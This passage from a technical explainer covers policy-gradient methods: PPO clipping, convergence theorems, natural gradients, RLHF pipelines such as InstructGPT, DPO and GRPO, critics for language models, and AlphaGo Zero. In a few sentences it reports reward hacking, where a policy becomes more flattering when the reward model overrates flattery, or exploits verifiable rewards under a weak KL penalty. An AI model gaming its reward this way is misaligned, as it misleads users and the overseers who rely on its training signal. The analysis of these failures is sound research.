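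Clipping doesn't keep the policy within the range that TRPO's bound requires. Once a sample's ratio passes its limit in the favourable direction, that sample's gradient becomes zero, but nothing pulls the ratio back. Updates from other samples can push it further because they change the same parameters. Clipping also acts only on sampled actions, but the bound depends on the largest change in any state.

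The ratio for a common action may never reach the limit. Suppose that one of two actions has a probability of 0.9 and a positive advantage. Its probability can rise to 0.9999 while its ratio only reaches 1.11, so its samples keep increasing its probability, and the other action becomes a thousand times less likely. Even if every ratio in every state stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, D could be as large as 0.1, which is about 20 times the largest change for which the bound can guarantee an improvement at γ = 0.99.

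*An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) makes the more general point that the surrogate used in TRPO and PPO is not a lower bound on the return, and guarantees improvement only for small steps. It also explains that PPO needs some limit because the policy that maximises the surrogate puts all its probability on the action with the highest value. Without clipping or a bonus for randomness, PPO's policy could quickly become deterministic. The evidence that clipping works is experimental.

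### When does gradient ascent reach an optimal policy?

The general guarantee for policy-gradient methods is weak. With suitable step sizes, the gradient approaches zero if J is smooth and the gradient estimates are unbiased with limited noise. But a policy where the gradient is zero (a stationary point) need not be good. For example, the gradient is zero if only a few states give rewards and the policy never reaches them.

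Agarwal and colleagues show how extreme this can be in a chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. Their parameters are the action probabilities themselves, and they consider policies that take the correct action less than a quarter of the time in every state. With about 600 states and γ = 600/601, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹, even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the optimum. This gradient is exact, so more data would not help. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the same problem in a reasonable time.

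Another difficulty with softmax policies is that their gradient is close to zero near every deterministic policy, good or bad, because it contains the action probabilities as factors. A softmax policy also never becomes fully deterministic, since this would require infinite differences between preferences. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless proved that exact gradient ascent on a table of preferences converges to the optimal values in every state, provided the step size is small enough and every state has some chance of starting an episode.

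The proof first shows that no state's value ever falls, so the values converge. If some action still had a positive advantage in the limit, its probability would have to shrink to zero, because otherwise the gradient would not vanish. Most of the proof shows that gradient ascent cannot shrink such an action's probability to zero. So the improvements can become very small, but they don't stall at a suboptimal policy as they did under the halfway rule.

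*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that the condition on starting states matters, using an example in which the agent never leaves the state where it starts. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient there is always zero, and the policy there may remain bad. The paper leaves open whether the condition is necessary when states are better connected.

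They also proved that, under the same conditions, the shortfall from the optimal return after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. The constant contains 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that an optimal action has in any state at any time during training. The bound is therefore a million times larger when c is 0.001 than when c is 1.

Their experiment with one state and three actions, worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, shows how much the starting policy can affect the speed of learning. Gradient ascent came close to the optimum within 100 steps when the initial probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but took more than 7,000 steps when they were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. In both cases, the first two actions are much better than the policy's average, and the probability of the likelier one grows faster. When that is the action worth 0.9, the average soon rises to nearly 0.9, so the best action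 has a small advantage as well as a small probability.

In problems with many states, the delay can be far longer. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct problems with at most three actions per state, where the number of steps is at least

(c₁ / α) × |S| to the power 2^(c₂ / (1 − γ))

Here |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This is the time needed to reduce the average shortfall to 0.07 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The result holds when γ is above 0.96, there are enough states, and the step size is small, as it is in the convergence proofs. The gradients are exact, the initial policy chooses all actions equally often, and episodes start equally often in every state, so neither noise nor a poor start explains the delay.

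The delay builds up along a chain of key states. The number of steps each state takes to converge is at least about the number for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 steps, the 21st takes at least about 10¹⁷³. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to optimal actions whose probabilities come close to zero. The two-state example suggests how this can happen, since "move" looks bad, and so loses probability, until the policy in B improves.

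This is consistent with the 1/t rate, because c can be extremely small. So a proof of convergence is little evidence that training will finish in a useful time.

One remedy is to penalise small probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues use a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, and prove that the number of steps needed is then polynomial in the size of the problem. A milder and more common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Mei and colleagues prove that the remaining error then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the policy converges to the optimum for reward plus bonus, not for reward alone. In their three-action problem, an entropy weight of 0.1 would leave the best action with a probability of only 73%. Gradually removing the bonus might solve this, but they could prove only partial results.

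### Natural gradients and soft policy iteration

The natural policy gradient, which Kakade proposed in 2001, measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes instead of how much the parameters change. For a table of softmax preferences, this cancels the factors N(s) and π(a | s) in the ordinary gradient and leaves only the advantage. The update becomes the exponential-weight rule, now with a step size β:

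new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(β × adv(s, a))

In each state, the same policy maximises its average advantage minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the old policy. This makes the update a form of mirror descent, a general optimisation method that balances improvement against distance from the current solution. Belomestny and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning algorithms have a similar interpretation.

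Agarwal and colleagues describe the update as soft policy iteration. As β grows, the KL penalty weakens and the policy approaches the greedy one. In state B, "stay" became the more likely action after seven steps with β = 1. With β = 7, one step is enough and raises the probability of "stay" to 0.69. With β = 20, one step reduces the probability of "return" to less than one in a million.

With exact advantages, even a very large step cannot make the policy worse, because the new policy's average advantage is non-negative in every state and the policy improvement theorem applies. The large step from A to B in the earlier example failed because the candidate policy chose a bad action in B.

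If training starts from equal probabilities, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is not too small, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the natural gradient's shortfall is at most e after 2 / ((1 − γ)² e) steps. For γ = 0.9 and e = 1, this is 200 steps, however many states and actions there are. Their bound for ordinary gradients with the penalty on small probabilities is at least 3 × 10¹⁴ steps for 100 states with 10 actions each. Both bounds are upper limits, so comparing them doesn't prove that the natural gradient is faster. As Li and colleagues point out, that also requires a lower limit for the ordinary gradient, which they prove.

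Only part of this guarantee holds when the policy is a neural network, because the algorithm must estimate the advantages and the network may be unable to match the update they imply exactly. For this case, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that includes the error on the states a comparison policy visits. The bound applies to the best policy found during training rather than the last one.

The table summarises the conditions for these results, which all concern the return under the specified reward. The results in every row except the first require exact gradients or advantages and a separate preference for each state-action pair.

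| Method | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient in general | Smooth J, unbiased gradients with limited noise, suitable step sizes | Gradient approaches zero |
| Softmax gradient (Agarwal and colleagues) | Step size at most (1 − γ)³ / 8, every state can start an episode | Optimal values in the limit |
| Softmax gradient (Mei and colleagues) | As above, with step size (1 − γ)³ / 8 | Shortfall shrinks like 1/t, but the constant may be huge |
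| Softmax gradient, worst case (Li and colleagues) | Step size below (1 − γ)² / 5, γ above 0.96, many states | Exponential time or longer |
| Softmax gradient with entropy bonus (Mei and colleagues) | Every state can start an episode, small enough step size | Exponentially fast, but to the optimum for reward plus bonus |
| Natural gradient (Agarwal and colleagues) | Equal initial probabilities, any fixed positive step size | Shortfall shrinks like 1/t, whatever the number of states |

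### Is this still generalised policy iteration?

Policy-gradient methods count as generalised policy iteration under Sutton and Barto's broad definition, because the improvement need not be fully greedy. Actor-critic methods fit easily, since the critic evaluates the policy and the actor improves it. REINFORCE also fits if we count the return from a single episode as a very rough evaluation of the policy.

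Ghosh and colleagues make the connection more precise by splitting a policy-gradient method into an improvement operator, which produces a better policy, and a projection, which finds the closest policy that the network can represent. For REINFORCE, the improvement operator multiplies each action's probability by its value and rescales. An ordinary gradient update is a single step towards the projection. The operator can also raise the values to a power before multiplying. Larger powers favour the best action more strongly, and the improvement becomes greedy as the power goes to infinity.

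In state B, each full application of the basic operator multiplies the odds of "stay" by 10.1 / 9, or about 1.12. Making "stay" the more likely action would take 60 applications, or just one if the values are raised to the 100th power. On this view, REINFORCE and greedy methods differ mainly in how strongly they favour higher-valued actions. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adopts the same framework and notes that other improvement operators lead to more sophisticated methods.

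The projection can undo part of the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues tested higher powers on a grid of four rooms, using a policy that shared its parameters across all states. The policy improved faster at first but ended up suboptimal. It reached the optimum when they changed the projection to match the operator, or gradually lowered the power to one.

The split into two operators also depends on how we define the rewards. It requires positive values, so we may have to add a constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't affect the exact policy gradient, but it changes the "improved" policy. If every value in state B were 100 higher, the improvement operator would multiply the odds of "stay" by only 1.01. The operator is therefore one interpretation of the gradient step, and the algorithm never has to compute the improved policy.

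Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE are not a form of GPI if GPI means that a value function guides the policy towards greedy actions. REINFORCE has no value function to keep consistent with the policy, and its baseline is optional. Agarwal and colleagues use the term in roughly this narrower sense, listing GPI schemes under approximate dynamic programming and discussing policy-gradient methods separately.

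The definition of GPI matters when someone uses it to argue that a method reaches an optimal policy. The classical argument that GPI can stop only at an optimal policy does not cover gradient ascent, which can stop at any stationary point. This is true even if REINFORCE is called a form of GPI, so proofs of convergence have to rely on other conditions, such as a separate preference for every action and episodes that can start in any state.

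## How does RLHF-style fine-tuning depart from evaluate-then-improve?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training algorithms are mostly policy-gradient methods, so the limits on large steps still apply. RLHF also changes the evaluation half of generalised policy iteration by largely replacing the value function with a score for the finished answer. A penalty keeps the policy from fully maximising that score.

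### Text generation as a decision process

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The current state and action therefore fully determine the next state. The reward is zero until the answer ends, and there is usually no discount.

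Picking a token adds it to the text with no randomness, so the value of the token is the value of the longer text, and its advantage is the change in value it causes. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. A mistaken step that cuts this probability from 0.6 to 0.2 has an advantage of −0.4.

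In theory, RLHF fine-tuning is an easy problem. The text only grows, so no state recurs, and a length limit ends every answer. By Wang and Ross's theorem, Monte Carlo control with exploring starts would therefore converge if we could store a table of values. But the table would be far too large, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

We can also treat the whole answer as a single action. The prompt is then the only state and the episode ends after one choice, so this is a bandit problem. Each action's value is its reward, which doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't need to be re-evaluated when the policy changes. The value of a partial answer, by contrast, depends on how the current policy would continue it.

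### The InstructGPT pipeline

InstructGPT was an early family of assistants that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its pipeline had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors helped to write prompts and demonstrated good answers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result was the reference policy.
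2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score.
3. PPO trained the policy to score well on about 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

The reward model r rests on a simple assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

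probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If two answers' scores differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the demonstrations had an average score of zero.

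In the third stage, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is the reference policy. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and β sets the weight of this penalty. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token, and OpenAI applied the penalty at each token. Its purpose was to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

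This reward depends on the policy being trained, which is unusual for an MDP. The policy-gradient formula still works if we treat the penalty as a fixed reward at each update, because the extra term from differentiating log π averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline's contribution to the gradient does.

PPO also trained a critic to estimate the expected reward from each partial answer. Training for the final InstructGPT models also included some ordinary text, because models trained with PPO alone had become worse at several standard language tasks.

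OpenAI noted that the second and third stages could alternate, with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. That would resemble the classical cycle of evaluation and improvement. In practice, most of the comparisons were of answers from models that had been trained on demonstrations but not yet with reinforcement learning.

Even a policy that perfectly maximised this reward would not have behaved exactly as OpenAI wanted. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned an average over people who disagreed. OpenAI also told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, which it said were what it really cared about.

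### Reward model, critic and value

The reward model's score, the critic's estimate and the value of the current policy can all be on the same scale, but they measure different things.

| | What it applies to | What it is | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A finished answer | A prediction of human judgement | Stays the same |
| Value of the current policy | A partial answer | The expected reward if the current policy finishes it | Changes at once |
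| Critic | A partial answer | A learned estimate of that value | Changes only with more training |

Suppose a model is halfway through a maths problem and would finish correctly 30% of the time. After more training, it finishes correctly 90% of the time from the same point. The reward for a correct answer is still 1, but the value of the half-finished answer has risen from 0.3 to 0.9. A critic that still estimates 0.3 is out of date, as the value of "move" was in the two-state example.

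A good judge of answers is not necessarily a good critic. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict how often a particular 8-billion-parameter model would succeed from a given partial solution. Its mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt described the model's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the model's actual results had an error of 0.051.

Critics often start as copies of the reward model, as InstructGPT's did. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a critic has to catch up with a policy that is already competent. It also has to learn a value for every token from a single reward at the end of the response.

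Errors in the reward model and the critic have different effects. If the reward model overrates flattering answers, a flattering policy is optimal for that reward, and better optimisation makes the policy more flattering. An error in the critic needn't change what the policy learns on average. Shan and colleagues argue that critics are therefore resistant to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. This holds only when the critic is used only as a baseline, not when its estimates also replace later rewards.

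### One soft step from the reference policy

The best policy for the penalised reward has a simple formula. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum is over all possible answers. Now define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

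r(y) = β log (π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

This formula is the exponential-weight update of the natural policy gradient, applied once to the reference policy, with whole answers as the actions and a step size of 1/β. Using rewards instead of advantages gives the same policy, because subtracting the same number from every reward only changes Z.

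For example, suppose the reference policy gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74, and its probability rises to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9) = 0.45. With β = 0.1, the exponential is about 22,000 and the probability rises to 0.9996.

At β = 0.5, the reference policy scores 0.1 on the penalised objective and the optimum scores 0.25. The greedy policy, which always gives the second answer, scores −0.15. This is worse than not training at all, because the penalty outweighs the extra reward.

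The optimum stays at 0.45 however long we train at the same β. If we instead made each new policy the reference for another step, the probability would rise to 0.86, then to 0.98, and the policies would approach the greedy policy. Policy iteration also starts each improvement from the latest policy, whereas RLHF with a fixed reference policy optimises towards the result of a single step.

One improvement step over whole answers can achieve what takes several rounds at the level of tokens. Suppose a model's first token is X or Y with equal probability. X always leads to a reward of 0.5, while Y leads to 1 or 0, again with equal probability. Both tokens have a value of 0.5 under the reference policy, so a token-level improvement step does not favour Y. It only makes the better ending after Y more likely, and the next evaluation then gives Y a higher value. The formula for whole answers makes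 both changes at once. With β = 0.1, the probability of starting with Y rises to about 0.99.

In practice, we can't use the formula to find this policy, because calculating Z would require scoring every possible answer. PPO instead updates the policy in many small steps using sampled answers, and no theorem guarantees that it will reach this policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim at the same optimum without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, uses the rearranged formula, which writes the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, what remains is

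r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log (π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − β log (π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂))

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This is an ordinary classification problem on a fixed set of comparisons. It needs no separate reward model or critic, and training doesn't require sampling new answers.

In the example with β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × log(0.45 / 0.1) − 0.5 × log(0.55 / 0.9), which equals 1, the difference in rewards. So if people preferred the second answer 73% of the time, DPO with unlimited comparisons would reach the same policy as exact optimisation of the penalised reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds generally under mild assumptions, because every reward function that fits the preference model corresponds to some policy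 in this way.

For each comparison, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. In the DPO paper's experiments, the language model degenerated without this weighting. Using models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did as well or better at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

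DPO lacks the evaluation step of generalised policy iteration. It never measures how good the current policy's answers are, and it learns only from comparisons that people made before training began. This saves a lot of computation but has two weaknesses, which follow from the formula.

If everyone in the data preferred the second answer, no finite difference in rewards would fit perfectly. The loss would keep falling as that answer's probability approached 1, whatever the value of β. The penalty in the original objective would then give no protection. (A separately trained reward model would also push its scores apart on such data, but trainers can stop it early or limit its scores before any policy uses them.)

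The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. It can decrease while both probabilities fall, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared. This is a coverage problem like the ones in approximate policy iteration.

### GRPO and its group average

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps reinforcement learning but drops the critic. The saving is large because the critic is typically as big as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Trainers can use GRPO with a reward model, but they often use it with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests.

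For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. The advantage of an answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The policy then takes a PPO-style clipped step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually puts the KL penalty directly in the loss rather than in the reward, and often draws far more answers per prompt than other methods.

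If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens about 10% of the time when the policy's success rate is 25%, and about 92% of the time when it is 1%. At a 1% success rate, even 64 answers will all get the same reward more than half the time. *OR Else* (2026) states more generally that the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

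Giving every token the same advantage looks crude, since a correct first step in a wrong answer gets the same downward push as the mistake that follows it. But over many answers, a good first step appears more often in the correct ones and gains probability. Parthasarathi and colleagues call the group mean a biased estimate of the value after the first token. That is true of the estimate, but the mean is only a baseline, so the average gradient doesn't point the wrong way. (The mean includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks the average update by a factor of 7/8 in a group of eight and leaves its direction alone.)

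Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Ignoring groups in which every answer gets the same reward, it gives a prompt with a 1% success rate about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. With a reward model, it can also magnify trivial differences. Two answers that score 3.00 and 3.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they scored 0 and 3.

*OR Else* also reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias towards longer answers. One cause of the bias is that the usual loss averages over the tokens in each answer. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which favours long wrong answers over short ones.

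### How GRPO's success rate changes

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what GRPO would do in an idealised case. The rewards are 0 or 1, there is no clipping, and each round finds the exact optimum of the average advantage minus the KL penalty. If p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the advantages are

√((1 − p) / p) for a correct answer and −√(p / (1 − p)) for a wrong one

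So when success is rare, GRPO mainly reinforces the correct answers, and when it is common, GRPO mainly penalises the wrong ones.

The optimum in each round is again the reference policy times an exponential, with the advantage in place of the reward. The two advantages differ by 1 / √(p(1 − p)), which gives the next success rate:

odds of success after the round = reference odds × exp(1 / (β √(p(1 − p))))

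The previous policy affects the new one only through p, because every round starts again from the reference policy. The exponential is always greater than 1, so each round produces a policy with a higher success rate than the reference policy. Mroueh proves that any success rate the process settles at is also higher than the reference rate.

A round of GRPO can lower the success rate. With a reference rate of 25% and β = 2, the success rate rises to 51%, falls to 47.5% and then settles near 47.6%. With a reference rate of 0.1% and β = 5, it jumps to about 35%, drops to 0.15% and climbs to about 14%. These swings occur because rare successes get a very large advantage, which shrinks as soon as they become common. GRPO's rounds are therefore not classical policy improvement steps, even when the success rates are exact. Mroueh proves convergence only when training starts close enough to a fixed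 point and β satisfies a condition.

Mroueh also trained a model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems, using β = 0.1. Its success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, far from the limit predicted by the idealised formula, which at that β is nearly 100% for any question with some initial success. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors, and the test questions also differed from the training questions. Training made little difference on questions that the original model never answered correctly, which closely matches the theory.

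Verifiable rewards avoid a reward model's errors, but they measure only what the program checks. Mroueh cites earlier work that found reward hacking with verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

### Do language models need a critic?

An accurate critic would show where an answer went wrong, so updates would be less noisy. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can train such a critic for a language model and how much it would help.

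*VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's critics often gave imprecise estimates and failed to separate promising steps from unproductive ones. It proposed stopping partway through an answer, letting the policy finish it several times and averaging the results. This is Monte Carlo evaluation, which is possible here because a program can restart a text from any point. The method consistently outperformed PPO on several maths tasks, but Parthasarathi and colleagues note that the extra answers require far more computation.

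The critic's design may be the problem. A typical critic reads a partial answer and outputs one number. Shan and colleagues trained such critics to predict the success of a fixed policy, so the target didn't change during training. Critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, and the results varied sharply between random seeds. Their explanation is that some value functions need a long chain of dependent calculations, which a network of fixed depth probably can't do in one pass. The theory shows this for specially constructed problems, but not for maths solutions.

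Their alternative, GenAC, is a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its errors were smaller and fell as the model grew. It picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. The gain in full training was modest, with GenAC averaging 51.9% on six maths benchmarks and GRPO 50.2%. GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, though Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this.

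Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, ran a test more relevant to training, checking whether a critic's estimate rises when a step helps and falls when it hurts. They took nine points in each answer and ran 128 continuations from each point to estimate the true values. PPO's critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim cut the chance of success, as estimated from the continuations, by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate went up by 4.

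Their critic adds up a contribution from each token. The design comes from Bayes' rule, which for a fixed policy and rewards of 0 or 1 gives

new odds of success = old odds × (token's probability in successful answers / its probability in failed ones)

Both probabilities are for the next token, given the text so far. If the chance of success is 0.5 and the next token is three times as likely in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds of success become 3 to 1 and the value becomes 0.75. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the critic can keep a running total of the log-odds.

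The table shows average accuracy on maths benchmarks. The two studies used different benchmarks and training data, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study and policy | GRPO | PPO with an ordinary critic | PPO with the new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
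| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

In every row, training with an ordinary critic works about as well as training without one. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) similarly found that a group-based baseline matched or exceeded PPO on standard benchmarks. One plausible reason is that an ordinary critic learns roughly how hard each prompt is, which the group average already measures, but learns little about where an answer fails.

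It is less clear why Wang and colleagues' critic helps so much. When they trained critics for the same fixed policy with the same loss, their critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary critic 50.7%. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a gain of seven or eight points. But during full training, the signs of its advantages agreed with the sampled estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. With complete returns, the critic is only a baseline, so it can help only by reducing noise and steadying updates. Their training curves fit this explanation, with smaller gradients and a policy that lost randomness more slowly.

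Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that methods without a critic still use value information. Computing gradients during training passes a signal backwards from later tokens to earlier ones through the attention layers. In a simplified model where text changes smoothly instead of token by token, they show that this signal equals, on average, the gradient of the value function. For real tokens the match is only approximate, and their bound on the error is smaller when the policy is less random.

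Their experiment is a weak test of this idea. They took checkpoints of a billion-parameter model from various points in its pretraining and rewarded each for copying a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. A score based on their theory predicted which checkpoints would gain most from reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of about 0.60. But the answer was a single token, so the task didn't require assigning credit over a long chain of steps. They describe the set-up as partly toy-like.

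They also start from the claim that classical theory predicts critic-free methods will fail on long tasks, but as REINFORCE shows, the theory predicts updates that are noisy and still correct on average. With a pretrained policy that often succeeds and many samples per prompt, the noise may be manageable. A gradient signal inside the network, even if it reflects the value function, isn't an estimate that the algorithm can check or use to compare actions, so it isn't policy evaluation in the usual sense.

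Better credit assignment may not require a critic. Parthasarathi and colleagues changed how GRPO weights tokens so that the update at each token also affects earlier ones. Their version scored on average more than 3 points higher than GRPO across five maths benchmarks. The evidence so far favours better credit assignment over ordinary critics, but nearly all of it comes from small models and tasks with checkable answers. It is weak evidence about fine-tuning on human preferences, where the reward is uncertain.

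### What evaluates, what improves and what is guaranteed

The guarantees in this table concern the reward model's score, the program's check or the recorded preferences.

| Method | What evaluates | What improves | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A reward model scores finished answers, and a critic estimates the current policy's expected reward | Clipped gradient steps on the reward minus a KL penalty | The penalised objective has a known optimum, but there is no proof that PPO reaches it |
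| GRPO | A reward model or program scores finished answers, and the group average replaces the critic | Clipped gradient steps, with one advantage for the whole answer | With rewards of 0 or 1, exact optimisation and no clipping, each round beats the reference policy but not always the previous round (Mroueh) |
| DPO | Nothing evaluates the current policy; earlier human comparisons take the place of evaluation | Gradient steps on a classification loss | The loss has the same optimum as the penalised objective if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover all answers and the network can represent the result (Rafailov and colleagues) |

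## Which training methods keep evaluation and improvement separate?

In Ghosh and colleagues' account of policy gradients, the algorithm never computes the improved policy. Some other methods do. They use extra computation to search through possible moves or choose among several answers, so that they act better than the network does alone, and then train the network to imitate the result.

The change in return therefore has two parts:

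J(new network) − J(old network) = [J(improved policy) − J(old network)] − [J(improved policy) − J(new network)]

The first bracket is the gain from improvement, and the second is the loss from imitation. With exact values, the policy improvement theorem can guarantee that the gain isn't negative, but it puts no limit on the loss.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as policy iteration. For any board position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

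1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which follow lines of play from the current position. At each position along the way, it picks the move with the highest Q plus a bonus. Q is the average estimate for the positions that the search has found after that move. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages.
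2. **Play.** The program picks a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ controls the randomness. It plays both sides until the game ends and records the winner.
3. **Training.** The network's move probabilities shift towards those of the search, and its estimate of the winner shifts towards the actual winner.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search tries them 200, 1,300 and 100 times. With τ = 1, the search's probabilities are about 0.13, 0.81 and 0.06, so training makes the second move more likely. The loss for the position, leaving out a small penalty on large weights, is

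(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's estimate of z, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The first term trains the evaluation and the second trains the policy. Since the search chose the moves in these games, z is a sample of the improved policy's value, and the network playing alone might have lost from the same position.

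How well an imitating network plays also depends on whom it imitates. Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training.

They then trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, with five seconds of thinking time per move.

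| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also used human data | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

The search adds 2,130 Elo points, so by the usual formula the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. One reason the network never matches the full program is that the search relies on the network, so improving the network also improves the search. The gap matters little in Go because the program can also search during real games. It would be a serious problem if people used the network alone, as they usually do with a language model.

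The improvement theorem doesn't fully cover AlphaGo Zero, because the search relies on the network's estimates. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) says the search is a policy improvement operator only as long as those estimates are accurate enough. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent changes whenever the network does. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that always adopts the best reply to its previous version cycles through the three moves forever.

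To guard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after it had won 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, dropped this test and updated a single network continually. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero still overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and that the final version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

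### When a short search makes the policy worse

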